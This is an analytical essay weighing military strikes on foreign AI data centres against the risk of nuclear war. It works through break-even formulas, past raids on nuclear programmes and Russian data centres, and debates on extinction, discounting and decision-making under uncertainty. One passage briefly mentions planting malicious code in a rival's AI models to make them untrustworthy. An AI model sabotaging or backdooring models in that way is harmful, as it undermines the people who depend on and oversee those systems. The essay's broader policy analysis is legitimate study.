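Most examples so far assume that a strike removes a fifth of the danger from a training run. This share, r in the break-even formula, gets far less attention than the odds of extinction or the harm of nuclear war, but the result is just as sensitive to it. r includes only danger that is permanently removed, so it is zero for a strike that merely postpones the danger.

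### One site under a ban, or one competitor in a race

A strike would remove the most AI risk if it hit the only forbidden training site left under a ban like MIRI's. The country that owns the site would keep its engineers and whatever they had learned, but it would need thousands of specialised chips to start again, and Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition track every new chip. Such a strike could plausibly remove more than half of the risk for several years.

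In an open race, the same strike achieves much less. Suppose the leading developer would reach superintelligence in 24 months and its nearest rival in 30. Setting the leader back by two years postpones the first superintelligence by only six months, because the rival gets there first. Scher and colleagues estimate the United States' lead over China at roughly six months as well. The delay could be longer if the rival had been copying the leader's methods and must now work them out for itself. But if the rival is more careless than the leader, the strike could increase the danger.

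The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If risk were proportional to computing power, an American strike that destroyed every AI chip in China would remove only about a tenth of the two countries' combined risk. Risk isn't strictly proportional, since one reckless project may be more dangerous than nine careful ones. Still, an American president could remove far more of the risk at home without starting a war.

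A strike also cannot recall models that developers have already published. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, both a few times the limit in MIRI's draft. Stronger open models have followed. A state that lost its data centre could build on one of these models instead of starting from scratch.

### What survives the bombing

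Ukraine showed in October 2026 how little it takes to disable a data centre. Within four nights, its drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the raids as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports that all three of Yandex's supercomputers went out of service indefinitely. The sites used outside air for cooling, and specialists thought the fans had probably drawn in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards. Cleaning the equipment could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because they are hard to get.

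Russia resembles the lone project under a ban because it has trouble replacing chips. But Russia was never close to the leaders in AI, so the raids can't have removed much of the danger of an AI catastrophe. The biggest training sites also use liquid cooling, which should protect them better against soot.

A country with a steady supply of chips would recover much faster. Suppose it doubles its stock every year, loses three-quarters of it in an attack, and then installs all the new chips it had planned. After one year it has 1.25 times its original stock instead of twice as many. After three years it has 7.25 times instead of eight, so the attack has made little difference. To prevent this, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly or bomb the chip factories as well.

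The surviving chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates this improvement at about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4 would fall in about five years from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, the most that MIRI's draft allows. The draft restricts research on algorithms for this reason, but a state outside the ban would ignore the restriction.

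However, researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a bombed country would probably improve its algorithms more slowly. In the model behind the 3.5-fold estimate, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a more alarming possibility, an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. If that can happen, a strike has to come before AI takes over the research. But the evidence of danger is weakest at that stage, and few governments would risk a war on that evidence.

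Analysts also disagree about how many sites an attacker would have to destroy. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its sites. Delaney replies to arguments of this kind that computing power is still very centralised and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. An attacker might also plant malicious code in a rival's models, or claim to have done so, making the rival afraid to use them for military work. Threats of attack can drive projects into hiding, where no strike can reach them.

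### What slowing a company's training achieves

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of two to three days for how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments in the meantime and will have better methods when pretraining starts.

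Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That is far longer than the delay from the six-week pause, because the wait slows the research itself and recurs each time a new model is ready to help build the next one.

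Bombing a data centre is only partly like the six-week pause. A strike would destroy the chips used for experiments as well as those used for pretraining, and might kill some of the researchers, so the disruption would set AI development back more than a pause of the same length. But a government that had just been bombed would have a strong reason to hurry afterwards, whereas a company that pauses voluntarily has no particular reason to.

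A closer comparison is the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) to limit capabilities research to 15% of AI companies' computing power. The paper roughly estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A company in its example starts out using 64% of its computing power for this research, so the limit would cut its research computing by about three-quarters. A strike that destroyed three-quarters of a country's chips might cause a shorter delay, because the government could shift surviving chips from ordinary customers to research. If the country also started at 64% and put all its surviving chips into research, its research computing would fall by only about 60%, and it could start replacing the lost chips at once.

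These estimates all come from one group's models, which nobody has tested against a real slowdown. But by every estimate, interrupting one training run would remove little risk if the research behind it continued.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have more experience of bombing nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq, before it began operating. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Defenders of the raid argue that without it, the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 might have faced a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein.

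Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that French engineers and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Saddam put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which grew from 400 people to 7,000 according to Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack delayed Iraq in the short run but made its leaders much more determined to get a bomb.

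Both sides have a point, because the Israeli raid closed one route to a bomb and encouraged Iraq to take another. The new programme failed mainly because Iraq lost the 1991 war and inspectors then dismantled what they found. An attacker who carries out a similar raid on an AI project can't count on the same outcome, especially against a nuclear power, which nobody is going to defeat and inspect.

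The American and Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025 show how hard it is to measure the delay a strike causes, even afterwards. President Trump said the main enrichment sites had been obliterated. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the setback at only a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

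Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran may have moved before the bombing. An AI project could similarly save a copy of its half-trained weights and research code on a few drives. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war, though not only over the nuclear programme.

An attacker with the same range of estimates for an AI project would know little about how much risk its strike had removed. If each year of delay takes one percentage point off a 10% risk from AI, and a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, the break-even risk of nuclear war is 1% for a three-month delay and 8% for a two-year delay.

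AI chips destroyed in a strike would be harder to replace than uranium centrifuges, because hardly any country can make advanced chips, whereas Iran could build its own centrifuges. But the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling, which makes it easier to recover from a strike, while the work needed to enrich a given amount of uranium is fixed by physics.

### What a delay is worth

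A strike that only delays the same danger by two years prevents no deaths from AI, but it may give people two more years of life. Postponing the 800 million expected deaths from a 10% danger by two years adds 1.6 billion years of life. If the average person has about 40 years left, that is equivalent to preventing 40 million deaths, and the delay alone would justify a strike only if the war risk were below 2%.

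The delay is worth more if people use it to make AI safer. Dario Amodei has argued that even "an extra year or two" could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

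Extra safety research may also reduce risk more than extra time does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates AI companies moving computing power from their customers to safety research early on. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater to begin with. New capabilities arrive no later, so all of the improvement comes from the safety research. The best policy tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody can yet measure, but they are a reason to ask how an attacker plans to use the time gained by a strike.

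Take a state outside the ban whose project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and a strike that delays it by two years. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the state joins the ban during the delay, which ends the danger. If it resumes the project instead, safety research done elsewhere has lowered the danger to 8.9%. The remaining danger is 90% of 8.9%, or about 8%. The strike has therefore removed two of the original ten percentage points, so r is 20%, and

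break-even war risk = 0.2 × 0.10 × 8 billion / 2 billion = 8%

If the bombing makes the state hurry and neglect safety, the danger might be 12% when it resumes training. Even with the same one-in-ten chance of a settlement, the overall danger rises to 10.8%, so r is negative and the strike isn't worth any risk of war. The strike does more harm than good once the danger on resumption passes about 11%. The attacker would therefore need to share its safety research with the state it bombed and offer that state a way to join the ban.

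The ranges for r in the table are rough judgements, not measurements. The break-even figures again assume a 10% danger and a war that kills 2 billion people.

| Target | Share of the danger removed (r) | Break-even war risk |
|---|---|---|
| The only forbidden site under a working ban, with no new chips available | 20% to 70% | 8% to 28% |
| One competitor's site in an open race | 0% to 10%, or negative | 0% to 4% |
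| Most of a great power's large sites in an open race | 5% to 25%, or negative | 2% to 10% |

A brief raid on a large nuclear power adds perhaps a 1% to 10% risk of nuclear war. If the targeted AI project really poses a 10% danger, the benefit of a raid would usually justify that risk under a working ban, but usually not in an open race. Destroying most of a great power's large sites would delay its AI for longer, but it could easily add more than a 20% risk of nuclear war, at least twice the most that the benefit could justify.

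## Whether extinction is far worse than a war most people survive

The break-even figures so far count only the deaths of people now alive, which makes extinction four times as bad as a nuclear war that kills 2 billion. If we also count the loss of all future generations, L_A could be millions of times the loss from a war that humanity survives. That usually strengthens the case for a strike, but how much depends on whether the war could also cause extinction.

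### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that peace is the best of these and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the loss is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater" (quoted in *The New York Review of Books*).

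His reason was that humanity's future could be very long. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If 10 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, more than 10^17 people could still be born. Survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild and have those descendants, but after extinction there would be none. Rendall quotes an estimate that extinction would be "something like a million times worse", measured by the number of people who would never live.

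In 2013 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term "existential risk", estimated that there could be 10^16 future lives if humanity stays on Earth, and 10^52 if its descendants spread through space as digital minds. Even on the lower estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million expected lives.

Parfit's comparison was originally a reason to avoid nuclear war. McMahan (1986) likewise thought that Americans who asked whether it was better to be "red or dead" left out a nuclear war's effects on future generations. Supporters of a strike on a data centre also appeal to future generations, but to justify risking nuclear war.

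### The formula when only extinction counts

Suppose that the future is so large that nothing matters except whether humanity has one. Let V be the value of that future and e the probability that a nuclear war destroys it. An AI catastrophe then costs V, and a nuclear war costs e × V on average. V cancels out, which leaves

break-even war risk = r × p / e

In the first illustrative case, r × p is 2%, because a strike removes a fifth of a 10% danger. If e is 1%, the break-even war risk is 200%, so the strike is worth making even if nuclear war is certain to follow. If e is 20%, the break-even risk is 10%, only slightly above the 8% that comes from counting only people now alive. Caring about future generations can therefore raise the war risk a government is willing to accept by a lot or by very little, depending on e.

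The forecasts discussed earlier imply, very roughly, that e is 2% for a large nuclear war, which puts the break-even risk at 100%. But e has to include every way the war could deprive humanity of its future, such as by causing a permanent collapse of civilisation or making a later AI catastrophe more likely. If the war made such a catastrophe five percentage points more likely, e would be about 7% and the break-even risk about 29%.

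The formula also assumes that an AI catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. In the interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (Walker), the philosopher considered an AI that wiped out humanity and replaced it with artificial beings whose lives were far better than ours. He thought we should "wish them luck". Someone who agrees has to ask whether the beings that replaced us would be conscious and happy. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no successors, while a misaligned AI might fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, or that suffer.

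### Counting less of the future

Some philosophers reject the first step of the argument because they hold a person-affecting view of ethics, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born can't be deprived of anything, so on this view extinction is bad only because it kills 8 billion people and ruins what they cared about. Without the loss of later generations, the ratio of L_A to L_N goes back to four for a war that kills 2 billion.

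On a strict person-affecting view, the hardship of people born generations after a nuclear war may also count for nothing. The war would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations nearly everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed in peacetime. Those people might grow up hungry in ruined countries, but if their lives were still worth living, the war would not have made them worse off. Parfit thought this a serious objection to such views, and most people would count the hardship as a reason to avoid the war.

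The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people matter but argues that the usual estimates of their number are much too high. A strike might remove some of this decade's danger, but it would not reduce the dangers of later centuries, all of which humanity must survive to last a billion years. Singer's 2024 Bangkok Post article *Will humans survive the next 100 years?* cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction within a century. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries after surviving this one. At 10 billion births a century, that would mean about 50 billion future people rather than 10^16.

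The table shows how much this matters if r × p is 2% and a war that doesn't end in extinction kills 2 billion people.

| Future people counted | Break-even war risk if e is 1% | Break-even war risk if e is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% |
| 50 billion | 45% | 9% |
| 10^16 | more than 100% | 10% |

Thorstad's argument is uncomfortable for people who think the world is very dangerous, because the more dangerous they expect it to remain, the shorter the future they are trying to save. Their best reply is that the danger will fall. Once people have settled other planets, or an aligned superintelligence protects them, the risk of extinction might drop to one in 10,000 per century, and humanity could then expect to last about a million more years. But anyone who gives this reply must defend a prediction about the distant future as well as one about AI.

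Thorstad also objects that such estimates neglect how populations grow and shrink. Parfit's comparison depends on the population eventually recovering. If a war killed a quarter of humanity and the population stayed a quarter smaller forever, the war would also prevent a quarter of all future births, and extinction would be only four times as bad, however long the future was. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that in standard population models, reducing extinction risk isn't uniquely cost-effective. Europe's population recovered from the Black Death, though it took many generations, so a full recovery after a war seems more likely than a permanent shortfall.

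The future also counts for less under discounting, the common practice in economics of giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Suppose that 8 billion people would otherwise be alive in every future year, that each person killed in a war loses 40 years, and that the population then recovers. With a discount rate of 1% a year, extinction is about 12 times as bad as a war that kills 2 billion. At 3% it is about six times as bad, not far from the four-to-one ratio of deaths.

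People have good reasons to discount money, which they can invest, and benefits that may never arrive. Caring less about a death merely because it happens later is harder to justify. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now. Singer told Walker that all moments in the lives of sentient beings are equally important, though he also thought it nearly inconceivable that anyone could plan for people a billion years away.

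### What people now alive could lose by waiting

Bostrom later considered the interests of existing people alone in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence cuts everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failure kills everyone at once. If the probability of failure is x, going ahead increases life expectancy when

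(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not discuss strikes on data centres, but his numbers change the calculation a good deal. Suppose that a strike delays a project by two years, and that safety research during the delay cuts the danger from 10% to 8%. Without the delay, average life expectancy is 1,260 years (90% of 1,400). With it, about 124 million people die before the AI is ready, but everyone else has a better chance of surviving, so the average rises by ten years to about 1,270. A nuclear war that killed a quarter of humanity would shorten the average by about 317 years, so the break-even risk of war is about 3%, compared with 8% when only deaths count. If the delay cut the danger only to 9%, it would lower average life expectancy, and the strike would not be worth any risk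 of war.

This makes delay look harmful partly because the model assumes that everyone would share in the benefits. A state that defied the rest of the world to build superintelligence might keep the cures for itself, or use the AI to dominate everyone else. Life expectancy is also a poor guide when the stakes are this high. A 96% chance that everyone dies soon, with a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years, gives an average of 56 years and passes the simple test, yet few people would take the gamble. Bostrom's fuller models count each extra year of life as worth less than the one before, and he reports that they often still favour accepting high risks.

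In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who devised the thought experiment about the lunatic in Germany, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that the paper's person-affecting stance was correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

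### What governments already pay to prevent deaths

In their 2023 paper *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley try to avoid the dispute about future generations. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which they infer from how much people pay to lower their own risk of death slightly or accept to raise it. At that rate, lowering every American's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point prevents about 340,000 expected deaths and is worth $3.4 trillion. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States should spend far more than it does on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI catastrophes, even if only the lives of Americans now alive count.

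Estimates of the cost of human extinction can put a low value on each life. In 2004 the legal scholar Richard Posner, in an estimate Rendall cites, put the cost "very conservatively" at $600 trillion, which is less than $100,000 for each person then alive. At $10 million each, the lives of Americans alone would come to more than $3,000 trillion.

The argument works well for laboratories, vaccines and safety research because their cost is mainly money. A strike would kill people, possibly billions, so a high value per life raises its expected harm and its expected benefit in the same proportion. Cost-benefit analysis then gives the break-even formula that leaves out future generations. The test for striking is even stricter for a government that counts only its own citizens, because the war would kill a larger share of them than of humanity.

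Another reason Shulman and Thornley give for relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis is that voters would refuse the enormous sacrifices a government might demand if it acted for all future generations. Risking a nuclear war for people who may live in a million years would be such a sacrifice.

### How most people rank the three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They questioned 2,507 people in three samples, from the British public, the American public and British students. In their version of his question, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone.

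Parfit had guessed correctly. Participants thought people should prevent extinction, but fewer than a quarter of those who saw the basic version thought the step from 80% dead to extinction was the greater loss. Someone who thinks the step from peace to 80% dead is greater is treating extinction as less than twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80%. A government that weighed the two outcomes this way would accept only slightly more war risk than one that counted deaths.

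The answers changed with the wording. Nearly half of participants thought extinction uniquely bad when the question was about zebras, or when everyone became sterile and nobody was killed. More people also thought so when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and most did when survival would have led to a utopia. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

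An advocate of Parfit's view can fairly reply that people come closer to his answer once they think about the future. But the participants who imagined a utopia had to assume that survival would lead to one. The survivors of a nuclear war may have a much worse future, and so may people living under the government that wins an AI race.

### Singer's warning

In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Singer warned against treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern. He argued that if the future is vast enough, every present problem shrinks to almost nothing, and almost any action that improves the odds of survival seems justified. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and the Nazis used the goal of a thousand-year Reich. Singer did not suggest that anyone now writing about extinction would support atrocities, but Marx had not expected a reign of terror in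 his name either. Torres, whom Singer credits with the point, made a similar comparison to mass murder and genocide in the *Taipei Times* (2023).

Mao Zedong is a closer parallel than any of Singer's examples. In November 1957 he told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of the world's 2.7 billion people. He said that imperialism would then be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would return to 2.7 billion within some years. He discounted more than a billion deaths because the population would recover, which is also why Parfit thought a war that killed 99% of people would be much less bad than extinction.

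The comparison with Mao is unfair to Yudkowsky in one respect, because Yudkowsky would accept the deaths to prevent everyone from dying, whereas Mao was willing to accept them for a better society. But each relied on a theory about the future that most of the people at risk did not share.

When Singer's article appeared, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that any moral view that ranks problems by importance could be used to justify atrocities, including Singer's own view of the suffering of farm animals. The reader thought it mattered more whether a view's supporters rejected violence, and had never seen a prominent researcher on extinction publicly recommend it. Less than 18 months later, TIME published Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes. Yudkowsky would reply that he was proposing lawful force by governments, but his article still shows that this kind of reassurance can quickly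 go out of date.

Another reader suggested a firm rule against committing an atrocity even to prevent a greater one. Such a rule would forbid a deliberate attack on a city, but a data-centre raid that might lead to war is a harder case. A third reader pointed out that failing to act can also be an atrocity, as when rich countries did not stop the Rwandan genocide.

Singer himself gives the best answer to the warning. He thinks extinction matters, and in the 2024 article he defended a proposal to spend 1% of the world's income on preventing it. In *The Hinge of History* he asked that people reduce the risk by means that also serve "present and near-future people". This suggests testing whether a strike would still be worth the risk if nobody counted future generations. A strike that adds a 5% risk of war passes in the first illustrative case, where the break-even war risk is 8%. It fails if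 the danger is 1% and the strike removes a tenth of it, because the break-even risk is then 0.4%. Someone who counts only extinction, and puts e at 1%, would still order that strike, because their break-even war risk is 10%.

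## How to weigh a speculative danger against a known one

Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and armed forces keep thousands of them ready. No AI has ever tried to wipe out humanity. Someone who gives both dangers a 10% probability may feel that the danger from AI should count for less, because nobody has seen anything like it. The opposing view is that a 10% probability should carry the same weight however someone arrived at it.

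### Bets with unknown odds

People tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, illustrated it in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people choose the first urn when offered $100 for drawing a red ball, and choose it again when offered $100 for a black one. No single estimate of the mixture justifies both choices, since anyone who thinks the second urn has fewer than 50 red balls should expect it to have more than 50 black ones.

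A dislike of unknown odds is a reason to give the danger from AI more weight, not less. Someone who prefers a known chance of winning money to an unknown one should also fear an unknown chance of dying more than a known one.

A very cautious government might judge each option by its worst reasonable estimate. Suppose it thinks a training run has a 0–20% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a strike would add a 1–10% risk of a war that kills 2 billion. In the worst case, leaving the run alone causes 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a strike is certain to cut the AI risk by a fifth, the worst case falls to 1.48 billion, so the government strikes. If the strike might not reduce the risk at all, the worst case rises to 1.8 billion, so the government holds back. Under this rule, a government is more inclined to strike when it is unsure how dangerous the AI is, but less inclined when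 it is unsure whether the strike would work.

Ben-Haim suggests a related way to choose between military options without probabilities. A government decides what result it must achieve, then prefers the option that would still achieve that result if its estimates were badly wrong. It may therefore reject the option that its estimates favor for one that depends less on those estimates being right.

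Sceptics have a better reason to discount the danger from AI: an untested theory shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Someone who thinks the danger is 1%, then reads a book that puts it near 100%, might reasonably end up at 5%. But that discount belongs in the estimate itself. If they settled on only 5% because the theory is speculative, they would be counting the same doubt twice by giving a 5% danger from AI less weight than a 5% danger of war.

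The danger of war is also less well known than it seems. The weapons exist, but nobody has seen what happens when one state bombs a nuclear power's data centre. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war are based largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, thinks even estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can be useful. They are useful when the figures being compared are far apart, but they don't help a government whose break-even war risk is 8% and whose estimates of the added risk run from 1% to 10%.

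### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

American philosophers faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Gregory Kavka's 1980 article *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* compared two policies for a superpower, each with a risk that nobody could measure. Keeping its nuclear weapons would carry a small risk of nuclear war, while giving them up would carry a larger risk of domination by its rival, which Kavka considered a lesser disaster.

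Without numbers, a government can't work out which policy has the smaller expected loss. It could instead use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but this rule ignores probabilities. A country that followed it would disarm to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of nuclear war, even if its rival was then certain to take over.

Kavka proposed a rule of "disaster avoidance": choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Since he thought domination after disarmament was much more likely than war under deterrence, he concluded that deterrence was permissible. The rule applies only if the chooser can rank the probabilities, even without measuring them, and the difference between them is more than trivial. The disasters must also all be intolerable and of roughly the same order of magnitude, and the graver one must not be very likely.

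Douglas Lackey, another philosopher, thought the difference in size between the two disasters mattered a great deal. *Immoral Risks* (1985) cites his earlier estimate that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least 15 times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. On that estimate, deterrence saves lives only if the war is less than one-fifteenth as likely as the attack. If the chance of war under deterrence is 2% and the chance of an attack after disarmament is 20%, war is only 10 times less likely, so Lackey's calculation favours giving up the weapons, while Kavka's rule favours keeping them.

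McMahan also argued for disarmament. His rule was to choose the policy that makes the worse disaster less likely, unless it makes the lesser one more likely by a significantly larger amount. This is closer to Kavka's rule than it looks, and they disagreed mainly about the facts. McMahan thought disarmament would not raise the chance of Soviet domination by much more than it cut the chance of war. He also gave great weight to future generations, and if a nuclear war could prevent them from existing, the two disasters are not similar in size.

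Striking a data centre and leaving it alone both carry a risk of extinction, the graver disaster. In the first illustrative case, that risk is 10% if the government leaves the training run alone. A strike cuts it to 8% but adds, say, a 5% risk of nuclear war, which raises the chance of at least one disaster to about 12.6%. The government should therefore hold back under Kavka's rule. It should strike if it is minimising expected deaths, because the war would kill only a quarter as many people as extinction. Kavka's rule permits a strike only if the added risk of war is below about 2%, whereas the usual break-even figure, based on expected deaths, is 8%.

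His conditions are hard to apply here too. Two billion deaths and 8 billion are of roughly the same order of magnitude only if future generations don't count. A government would also have to know whether a strike lowers the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of war. If it lowers the first by two percentage points and raises the second by somewhere between one and ten, nobody can rank the options with confidence. In the middling cases, people would need fairly good estimates to use the rule, even though it was meant for people who lack them.

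### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics often call the case for striking a Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it was prudent to believe in God even though God might not exist, because belief requires little sacrifice and damnation lasts for ever. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, uses the same reasoning to suggest why leaders might back down when threatened with nuclear war: the harm from backing down is limited, while the harm from war could be unlimited. The same kind of wager can therefore also be a reason not to bomb a nuclear power.

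A more modern version of the charge doesn't involve infinite stakes. Yudkowsky invented it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to it. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with far more money. The more the mugger offers, the less Pascal believes him. Then the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers an enormous number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks this is almost impossible, but however small a probability he gives it, the mugger can name a number large enough to outweigh his doubts. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

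Few people think Pascal should pay the mugger, but a government that ignored every tiny probability would also get into trouble. If it dismissed every one-in-a-million danger, it would have no reason to object to any of 100,000 training runs by another state that each had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, even though the total danger would be almost 10%. *A small chance of disaster* (Broome, 2013) argues that such a chance may be the most important consideration in a decision, and that people have to judge how bad the disaster would be to know whether it is. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on unlikely catastrophes to voting, which many people think worthwhile although one vote hardly ever decides an election.

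*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* challenges that defence. Its mugger has no magic powers and asks only for a pint of beer. He argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that buying him a drink would affect it. Anyone who lets a vast future outweigh every ordinary consideration may have to grant many requests like his.

Supporters of strikes can fairly reply that 10% is not a tiny probability, and that people insure their houses against much smaller risks. But a strike should be judged by r × p, the chance that it prevents a catastrophe, which is always smaller than the danger itself. The table shows what different values would justify. In the second column, only people now alive count, and the war is assumed to kill 2 billion. In the third, only the survival of humanity counts, and a nuclear war is assumed to have a 1% chance of ending it.

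| Chance that the strike prevents a catastrophe (r × p) | Break-even war risk, people now alive | Break-even war risk, survival of humanity only |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | more than 100% |
| 0.25% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 1% |
| One in a million | 0.0004% | 0.01% |

A brief raid on a large nuclear power probably adds at least a 1% risk of war, so for people now alive it is worth making only if r × p is at least 0.25%. Below that, a supporter has to appeal to future generations, and the comparison to Pascal's wager starts to become a serious objection. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is still far higher than the chance that the mugger in "Pascal's mugging" has magic powers, and engineers design dams against smaller risks. But engineers have records of past floods, whereas nobody can tell whether r × p for a strike is 0.1% or zero.

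Below 0.01%, even the appeal to future generations fails, because the raid would add more risk of extinction through war than it removed. A supporter could avoid this conclusion only by insisting that nuclear war could never end humanity. But then, if enough people could live in the future, almost any chance of preventing an AI catastrophe would justify the raid, and the supporter would be in the same position as Pascal with the mugger.

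### Precaution on both sides

Appeals to caution don't settle the matter either. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the statistician Nassim Taleb and colleagues, argues that anyone who wants to take an action suspected of risking severe, widespread harm must first show with near-certainty that it is safe. No one could show this for training a superintelligence or for attacking a nuclear power, so the principle rules out both.

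The paper applies the principle to genetically modified crops, which a cautious country can choose not to plant. A government that fears someone else's AI can't avoid the danger by declining to build its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In the standoff, waiting keeps the peace, and the more destructive a war would be, the more a country would have to gain to justify striking first. In the race, a developer that waits doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival can go ahead anyway. A government considering bombing a rival's data centre is in both situations, since an attack could start a nuclear war and waiting lets the rival keep training.

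Some versions of the precautionary principle favour action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one motive for them, which is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction. A government that accepts this can't wait for proof that the AI is deadly before it acts, but it must also take the risk of nuclear winter seriously without proof.

More research would help up to a point. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists a project on cases where investigating a possible catastrophe could itself cause one. Superintelligence is an extreme example, because the only conclusive test would be to build it.

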